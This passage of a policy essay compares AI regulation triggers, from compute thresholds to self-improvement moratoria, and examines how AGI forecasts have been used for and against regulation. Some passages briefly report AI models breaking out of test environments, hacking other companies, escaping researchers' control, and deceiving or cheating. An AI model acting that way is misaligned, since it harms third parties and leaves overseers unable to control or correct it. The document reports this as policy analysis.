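Both laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning, but a small amount of it can improve a model substantially. Suppose a company trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion fragments of text. This takes 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European threshold. The company then has the model make 10 million attempts at mathematics and coding problems, each 10,000 fragments long. Generating these attempts and learning from them takes about eight operations per parameter for each fragment, or 8 ×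 10^22 in total. That adds less than 1% to the compute, so the model could become much better at mathematics and stay below the threshold.

The leading companies use far more reinforcement learning than this, and their largest models cross the thresholds anyway. The gap matters more for a smaller company that improves someone else's open model. Under the Commission's guidelines, such a company generally takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the original model's training compute.

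Neither threshold counts the computation a model uses to answer. The same model needs about 200 billion operations for each fragment it writes, so a 500-fragment reply takes 10^14 operations. Making 10,000 attempts at a hard problem, each 50,000 fragments long, takes a million times as many. The extra computation may produce a far better answer, but it doesn't change the model's legal status.

A network of agents could also avoid the thresholds. Ten models that each took 9 × 10^24 operations to train would all be below the European threshold, even if together they had abilities that none had alone.

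Gradual progress will also weaken a fixed threshold. With the yearly gains in algorithms and hardware that Genewein and colleagues estimate, a developer could match the $139 million model after three years for about $1.5 million. Training would take 3.7 × 10^24 operations, which is below both thresholds. Some sceptics of scaling think a cheap new method is possible, and it could have the same effect in a single step.

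Fixed thresholds can also become too strict. As compute gets cheaper, more companies will train models using over 10^26 operations, including models that are no longer unusual or especially dangerous. Regulators can't raise a single threshold to exempt these models and also lower it to catch small but very capable ones.

### A first filter or a different target

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds as a first filter in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Compute is easy to measure and known early, so regulators can use it to pick out models that deserve a closer look, then use tests to decide what each developer must do. This is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because they would only have to go through some tests. It is a weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because regulators would not look closely at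 models below the threshold. The Commission's power to designate smaller models helps only if someone has already noticed the danger.

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) agree that compute is easy to measure but consider it a poor guide to many harms. People can use one model to write children's stories, screen job applicants and draft legal documents. These uses carry very different risks, even though the training compute is the same. Wang and colleagues would use technical thresholds sparingly and mainly regulate uses and their effects.

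That approach suits the view that AI will change society slowly, but it would not cover a model that nobody outside the company is using yet.

Governments could also regulate the company instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The law might cover a company once it spent a certain amount on AI research and development, perhaps $1 billion a year. Regulators could then examine everything the company did, including reinforcement learning, unreleased models and the AI agents that do its research. Bank supervisors similarly look at how a whole bank manages risk, not only at individual loans.

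This would fit best if AI research speeds up inside a few rich companies. It would miss a small group with a cheap method, and it would be hard to apply to a network whose agents belong to hundreds of firms. SB 53's stricter duties depend on revenue, so they would not apply to a start-up that raised billions of dollars from investors and planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence. A test based on spending would cover it.

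### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California's legislature passed a much more demanding bill, Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train, along with some expensive modified versions. Before training one, a developer would have needed a written safety plan, protection against theft and a way to shut the model down. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year, and the state's attorney general could have sued.

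Much of the dispute was about whether these harms were too speculative to regulate. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, objected that the bill focused on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrated harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill and thought its demands were light compared with the danger. Supporters could also point out that hardly any existing model was large enough to be covered. If very large models turned out to be harmless, the duties would cost their developers money but would not affect most of the industry.

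Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. In his veto message, he wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He objected that the bill took no account of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. But he also wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

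Newsom's point about size has held up fairly well, since reinforcement learning and better algorithms have made smaller models much more capable. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and mainly changed the duties it triggers. If the threshold misses a dangerous model under SB 53, the state loses a report. Under SB 1047, it would have lost a safety plan, an audit and a ban on unreasonably risky releases. Milder duties reduce the harm done by an imprecise threshold, but also the benefit of an accurate one.

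After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to study the question, and their 2025 report recommended "trust but verify". Companies would design and disclose their own safety practices, and the government would check their claims. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state bills had moved towards transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a later Carnegie report on implementing SB 53, presents the law as a response to the evidence dilemma because it should produce evidence for later rules. How much evidence it produces depends on decisions California is making now, such as how detailed companies' safety plans must be and how officials sort incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues add that the state still has to deal with the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

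New York followed a similar course. As the legislature passed it in June 2025, the RAISE Act would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it close to SB 53. From January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. According to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, the act has a revenue test only for "large" frontier developers, as California's law does. Illinois has passed a similar law.

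Winter and Bullock support these transparency rules as a way to prepare for stronger regulation. This works only if legislators use the resulting evidence to write better rules in time.

### The FRONTIER Act

Three major federal proposals were before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). They differ in what triggers these powers.

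Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. The original text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), combines a compute threshold with tests of the company's size:

| Developer | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model before release; report critical safety incidents |
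| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan; have an annual audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Let a licensed outside organisation assess its safety continuously |

A start-up that spends billions but sells nothing would stay in the lowest tier, because the higher tiers require both revenue and spending. Congress could fix this by requiring either one instead of both.

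The regulator would review the thresholds every two years but could only raise them, even though the bill also tells it to consider advances in algorithms, which are a reason to lower the compute threshold. If someone found a way to build very capable AI with less compute than the threshold, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. The rule makes sense only if the greatest danger always comes from the largest training runs.

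Other parts of the bill are better suited to automated research. Losing control of a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, so the bill would probably cover some of the 2026 break-ins. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and renewal would require a new finding. An outside assessor who discovered such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only very large developers would have these assessors.

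The bill defines catastrophic risk as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Even a severe loss of human influence would not qualify if it happened gradually, as in the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe.

The July bill would also have stopped states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft behind the bill the best federal framework so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so many state laws. In November, Trahan released a revised outline that would leave in place state laws that are more protective (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Technology companies want a single national standard because complying with many different laws is expensive. But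 letting states try different triggers would help if Congress guesses wrong about the route to AGI.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. According to Transformer, it would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This is a sensible protection against criminals, but it comes late if the main danger arises inside the company. A model could speed up AI research for months, or break out of a test, before its developer applied for approval.

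In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) described researchers losing control of AI agents and praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies. Such monitors could detect a takeoff during development that a check at release would miss.

The SAFE AI Act, which Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published as an outline in November, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs mentions models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, so the sponsors clearly had the events of 2026 in mind.

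Transformer reports that the draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Of the main powers in the three proposals, this one is aimed most directly at an intelligence explosion. It may also be easier to apply than a limit on the level of capability. For example, if METR's time horizons were all too high or too low by the same factor, their growth rate would be unaffected.

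Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures, however, would take effect 18 months after it became law. At the rate METR measured, time horizons would double five times in those 18 months, from 27 hours to 864, or about five months of full-time work. A new Congress starts on 3 January 2027, and bills that have not passed by then lapse. If the new Congress passed the act by the middle of 2027, most of it would take effect around the end of 2028.

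That would be soon enough if Erdil is right that full automation is more likely to arrive around 2040. If the AI Futures Project is right to expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, the limits on growth would start after the acceleration they are supposed to control. The government needs time to hire evaluators and write rules, but less time to start collecting incident reports, so Congress could let the simpler duties begin at once.

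### Making self-improvement the trigger

Some bills address automated AI research directly. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct a federal centre to track how well AI systems can research and develop their successors, according to the office of Rep. Whitesides, one of its sponsors. Such tracking would give the government better warning without requiring it to decide in advance how to respond.

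On 7 December, California legislators proposed a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reports. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) says that an earlier federal draft could conflict with the new bills, because it would override state laws on AI development for three years if Congress adopted it as written.

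A moratorium on self-improvement would apply regardless of how much compute a company used, but legislators would have to define self-improvement carefully. Because AI already writes most of the code at leading AI companies, a ban on using AI to help build AI would stop much of their ordinary work. A ban that applied only once AI did all the research might come too late. Legislators could set a threshold in between, such as AI doing half of the research, but regulators would then have to measure that share using the companies' own records.

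The table compares the main triggers. SB 1047 is included for its approach, although it never became law.

| Law or bill | Trigger | Route it fits | Route it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Larger training runs that lead to products | Automated research before a model goes on the market |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs | Larger and more expensive training runs | A cheap new method |
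| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 10^26 operations, with a revenue test for stricter duties | Larger training runs at established companies | A cheap new method, or a network of smaller agents |
| FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations, with revenue and spending tests for stricter duties | Larger training runs and automated research at established companies | A cheap new method, or a network of smaller agents |
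| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model, for the approval requirement | Gradual progress through released products | A takeoff inside a company before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier development, with possible limits on capability growth | Automated research that speeds up after the rules begin | A takeoff during the 18-month delay |
| California moratorium proposal | AI self-improvement | Automated research | A new method that people find, or a network of agents that does not improve itself |

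## How claims about AGI have been used to press for regulation or against it

Since 2023, companies, officials and campaigners have presented governments with conflicting guesses about how AGI will arrive, often along with a request for a particular measure. Whether the guess is correct does not determine whether the measure is a good one.

### The extinction statement of 2023

In early 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and technologists, including Elon Musk, signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. According to Cheddar, leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not sign it and rejected a voluntary pause.

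That May, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a different text, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The one-sentence statement ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It proposes no measures, which probably made it easier for opponents of a pause to sign. It also gives no date or route for AGI, so people who expected it in three years and people who expected it in fifty could agree on the wording.

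DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* reported that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction risk from AI, but Yann LeCun did not. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* also noted that no leaders from Meta, then LeCun's employer, had signed.

Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, proposed steps towards global governance of AI. "These scientists and experts have called on the world to act," he said. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that Guterres presented the statement as the uniform view of experts. They criticise his response more than the statement itself, whose organisers wanted to show that a growing number of experts took the risk seriously.

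Experts disagreed about whether AGI would be good or bad, and about whether it would transform society at all. Fisher and Severini think public debate usually skips the second question. They argue that technical knowledge can't settle it, because the answer also depends on beliefs about history and how technology develops. Hinton attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament, and called himself "mildly depressed".

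Past forecasts give both camps reason to be humble. In 1909, the historian Henry Adams predicted that technological progress would become almost infinitely fast by 2025. In 2005, Theodore Modis, a critic of such extrapolations, fitted a curve that showed internet use leveling off at about 72%. Internet use in the United States is now around 92%.

Someone who expects AGI in three years needs the relevant trends to last only about three years, so Fisher and Severini go too far when they say that people who expect AGI soon must assume that technology will keep growing exponentially.

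### Slow progress as an argument against rules

In August 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Sacks, an investor, was the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces a post by Sacks in full. Sacks reasoned that in a rapid takeoff, the leading model would improve itself and leave its rivals behind. Instead, he wrote, the best models had similar scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising. He welcomed this because competition among five American companies would make it harder for one company, or a company allied with the state, to control everything.

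His observations were broadly accurate but could not refute the forecasts, most of which placed the takeoff later. *AI 2027*, published that April, placed OpenBrain's rivals only three to nine months behind it and the start of dramatic acceleration in 2027.

A close race can also become uneven quickly. Suppose two companies are four months apart, and automated research makes each one ten times as fast once it reaches a certain point. By the time the second company reaches that point, the first has made 40 months of ordinary progress, even though the two would have looked evenly matched a year earlier.

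Sacks's claim that models did not set their own objectives was better supported. More than a year later, OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities and decided which results to pursue, according to Fortune (2026).

The post asked for no particular policy and admitted that the situation "could change". Later statements were less careful. Sriram Krishnan, another White House official, treated the idea of AGI arriving soon as disproved. Fortune (2025) reported that in November 2025 Sacks blamed public distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex" of wealthy donors. Fortune (2026) reported his warning in January 2026 that pessimism could lose America the AI race, and contrasted this position with calls for better safety infrastructure.

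These arguments are hard to reconcile. A few months of safety testing should do little harm if progress is gradual and every lead is brief. If a few months could decide the race, that is probably because AI might soon accelerate, which Sacks had said was not happening. He could reply that many small delays would weaken American companies even without a takeoff. That economic argument is reasonable, but it depends on how much each rule slows companies down, which can't be inferred from a failed forecast.

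### The appeals of 2026

By the summer of 2026, people at the leading companies were making the opposite case. Favaro and Clark published Anthropic's account of automated research on 4 June. The same month, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out his programme in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. On 28 July, employees of several companies released a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). In September, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the essay *An Alien Mind* (2026), and Amodei followed within days with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) on 30 November.

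| Text | Claim about the route | Measure it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Favaro and Clark, June | AI will probably automate much of AI research while people set the direction, and might later improve itself without them | An option to slow or pause, with a way to verify that others have done so |
| Amodei, June | One or two more years of scaling would probably produce "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" | Compulsory outside testing of large models, and government power to block them |
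| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Companies may be close to automating AI research, and the resulting acceleration is "hard to predict" | US support for an international effort to develop the tools for controlling the pace |
| Pachocki, September | The present speed of progress could continue into recursive self-improvement | Mandatory safety standards for further development, voluntary slowdowns until then, and international coordination |
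| Amodei, September | AI is already making AI progress drastically faster | Outside evaluators inside companies, limits on pace in democracies, and attempts at a global agreement |
| Amodei, November | Everything is now happening faster | A law with five elements, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement |

News reports sometimes exaggerated these requests. Fortune (2026) wrote in June that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause. Favaro and Clark had instead asked for the option to pause, and expected Anthropic to use it only if other leading developers verifiably paused too. They also described a future, which they thought unlikely, in which progress stalls for lack of a new idea, chips or electricity. In that case, having an unneeded option to pause would do little harm.

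Amodei's June proposal depends less on his forecast than his essay suggests. He says Anthropic supported only transparency rules in 2023 and 2024 because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and a fixed list of requirements could easily have put 95% of the effort into things that hardly mattered. He changed his mind mainly because of new evidence, above all the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview. Someone who expects scaling to stall next year could still want outside tests for that ability. The case for the much stricter rules he thinks may be needed later, when AI might resemble weaponizable nuclear material, does depend on further progress.

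*Pacing the Frontier*, the July appeal that the Institute for Progress reported, came from 1,171 employees by its own count, including Amodei, Pachocki and Meta AI's chief scientist. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the appeal calls for neither a stop nor a pause. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did not sign, but he said in an interview that developers might have to slow down, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*.

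The signatories pictured different futures. In a personal comment, Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Laura Weidinger of Google wrote that if AI was going to be as transformational as electricity, people should be deliberate about introducing it. Electricity is also Narayanan and Kapoor's favourite comparison. The request was modest enough that people with different views of how AGI might arise could support it.

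Pachocki's forecast is harder to assess because he bases it on OpenAI's internal results. One argument he gives against slowing down is that defenders will need much smarter AI to protect people from other AI. But he thinks no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

### Amodei's case for slowing down now

In September, Amodei argued that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were so weak that studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn much more from them. He thinks even one or two extra years would greatly reduce the danger.

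This gives a reason for waiting until 2026 that doesn't depend on having doubted the danger earlier. But it assumes that today's models are similar enough to later ones for research on them to remain useful. If Geoffrey Irving is right that behaviour could change unpredictably above human level, researchers would learn less from the extra time than Amodei expects.

In the November essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes the passage, in which Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Amodei says no incident prompted it. A commenter on the post added that Anthropic was also moving many researchers from capabilities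 to safety work.

The delay probably matters more to Anthropic than to the industry. Anthropic could lose a good part of its lead in six weeks, but overall progress might barely slow because competitors can keep training.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, called Amodei's essay a step in the right direction, "but not far enough". Lifland shares Amodei's belief that AI is automating its own research, but he wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by negotiations with China. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

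Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time alignment needs. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts that careful work will make AI turn out well but doesn't argue for it.

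### Trump's response

The US administration was less opposed to rules than its public statements suggested. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in July that officials privately considered a completely hands-off approach untenable. Fears about hacking had already led them to improvise regulation twice that summer, over models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The Associated Press reported that on 14 September, just after Amodei's first essay on pacing, President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". Two weeks later he announced a voluntary accord with six technology companies, which covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."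 *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reported that the White House was also considering making the accord binding. Amodei later wrote that the accord recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators, so Trump had accepted part of that measure even though he rejected the fear behind it.

Days later, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite the progress he had made with President Xi at their summit (The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). Reuters reported that in early November he told reporters he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

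Trump thus went from denying the danger to arguing that strong rules were a poor way to deal with it. Evidence about automated research bears directly on the first position, while the second depends more on what a rule would cost and whether China would gain from it.

### Reactions in China

Chinese commentators were suspicious too. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before its June appeal. An article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (*硅谷1100人签署声明要求政府建立机制控制前沿AI发展速度*, 2026) observed that regulation would make it harder for new companies to compete with the largest ones. But it accepted that the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* had seen AI's abilities grow faster than people could check and repair the systems.

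Amodei's proposals give China a further reason for distrust. He wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while keeping its restrictions on chip exports. In June he proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and deny them to adversaries. A Chinese official could easily conclude that pacing is meant to preserve America's lead, even if Amodei wants it for safety.

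### Who gains from each position

In 2023, the investor Marc Andreessen divided those who warned about AI into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists". Fisher and Severini quote his charge that some chief executives wanted regulation to create a cartel protected from start-ups and open-source competitors. Companies can also gain from the warnings themselves, because a product that might soon outthink everyone can attract investors.

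Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, has a similar suspicion but draws a different conclusion. He notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing the race down. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. His distrust of Amodei is therefore an argument for stronger outside control.

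Whether a rule protects large companies depends on its details. Compulsory testing above a high compute threshold costs the largest developers money but does not affect most start-ups. A limit on how fast everyone may improve would tend to keep the leading company ahead. Amodei says a coordinated slowdown would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a competitor might dislike it for that reason.

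Opponents of regulation also have commercial interests. Companies without safety duties save money and release products sooner, and investors such as Andreessen share in the profits. Sacks was an investor before he advised the White House. Dismissing warnings because the people giving them have a commercial interest would therefore mean dismissing these opponents' reassurances too.

A speaker's motives affect how strongly a claim counts as evidence. Suppose a company would warn of a danger 90% of the time if the danger were real, and 60% of the time if it were not, because warnings attract attention. A listener who thought the danger 20% likely should raise that estimate only to 27% on hearing the warning. Now suppose warning would lose the company money, so that it would warn 50% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. The same listener should then raise the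 estimate to 56%.

A self-interested warning is therefore weak evidence of danger, but the self-interest doesn't make the danger less likely. Actions that require a sacrifice are stronger evidence, though the size of the sacrifice can be hard to judge. Anthropic's six-week delay might have lost it revenue, but might also have reassured investors worried about accidents. Outside measurements such as METR's are better evidence than either side's motives, as long as the company doesn't control what the evaluators can see.

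### How forecasts can feed the race

In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that competition would help bring about superintelligence, because people would do almost anything to get it first. Fisher and Severini build on this to warn that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

In his essay, Pachocki doubts that greatly accelerating AI research is the right collective choice. Yet OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. Amodei describes a similar tension at Anthropic. He thinks a leading company has more power to make its rivals adopt good safety practices, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

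Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to a well-known problem in game theory. Suppose two companies value the possible outcomes like this, with higher numbers being better for the company:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | 3 | 0 |
| Company races | 4 | 1 |

Each company gets one more point by racing than by slowing down, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both slowed down. A government could solve the problem by imposing a penalty of more than one point for racing.

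If the companies come to believe that the first to build AGI will dominate the world economy, so that racing alone is worth 40 points instead of 4, the penalty would have to exceed 37 points to deter it. A forecast of enormous power can make a slowdown much harder to enforce, even if the forecaster meant it as a warning.

A forecast of danger has the opposite effect. If, in the original table, both companies lose an average of three points through accidents whenever either one races, racing alone is worth 1, less than the 3 points each gets from slowing down together. A company would still race if it expected its rival to, because it would get −2 instead of −3. But each would now slow down if it were sure enough that the other would too, which is why Favaro and Clark emphasize verification so much.

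Many appeals make both forecasts. In June, Amodei compared a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines. He was urging democracies to protect their lead, but a reader in Beijing could take the comparison as a reason to develop AI faster.

Forecasts also influence one another. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Altman and Musk endorsed, based its dates partly on surveys of experts. Fisher and Severini note that about 68% of respondents came from conferences the pollsters had organised, and that only 31% of those invited to the more recent survey replied. People who already took AGI seriously were probably more likely to answer.

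The AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, makes a broader criticism in its 2025 report *Artificial Power*, describing AGI as an argument to end all arguments. If AI is about to cure most major diseases, as Amodei expects within five to ten years, complaints about data centres or working conditions can seem petty. Fear can have the same effect, since almost any present harm looks small beside extinction or defeat by China.

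The use of AGI forecasts to argue for or against regulation is a good reason to ask what a forecast is based on and why it supports a particular measure, but not a good reason for forecasters to keep quiet. If they did, governments would know less about what was coming, while companies would still see their own internal results and could race on the basis of them.
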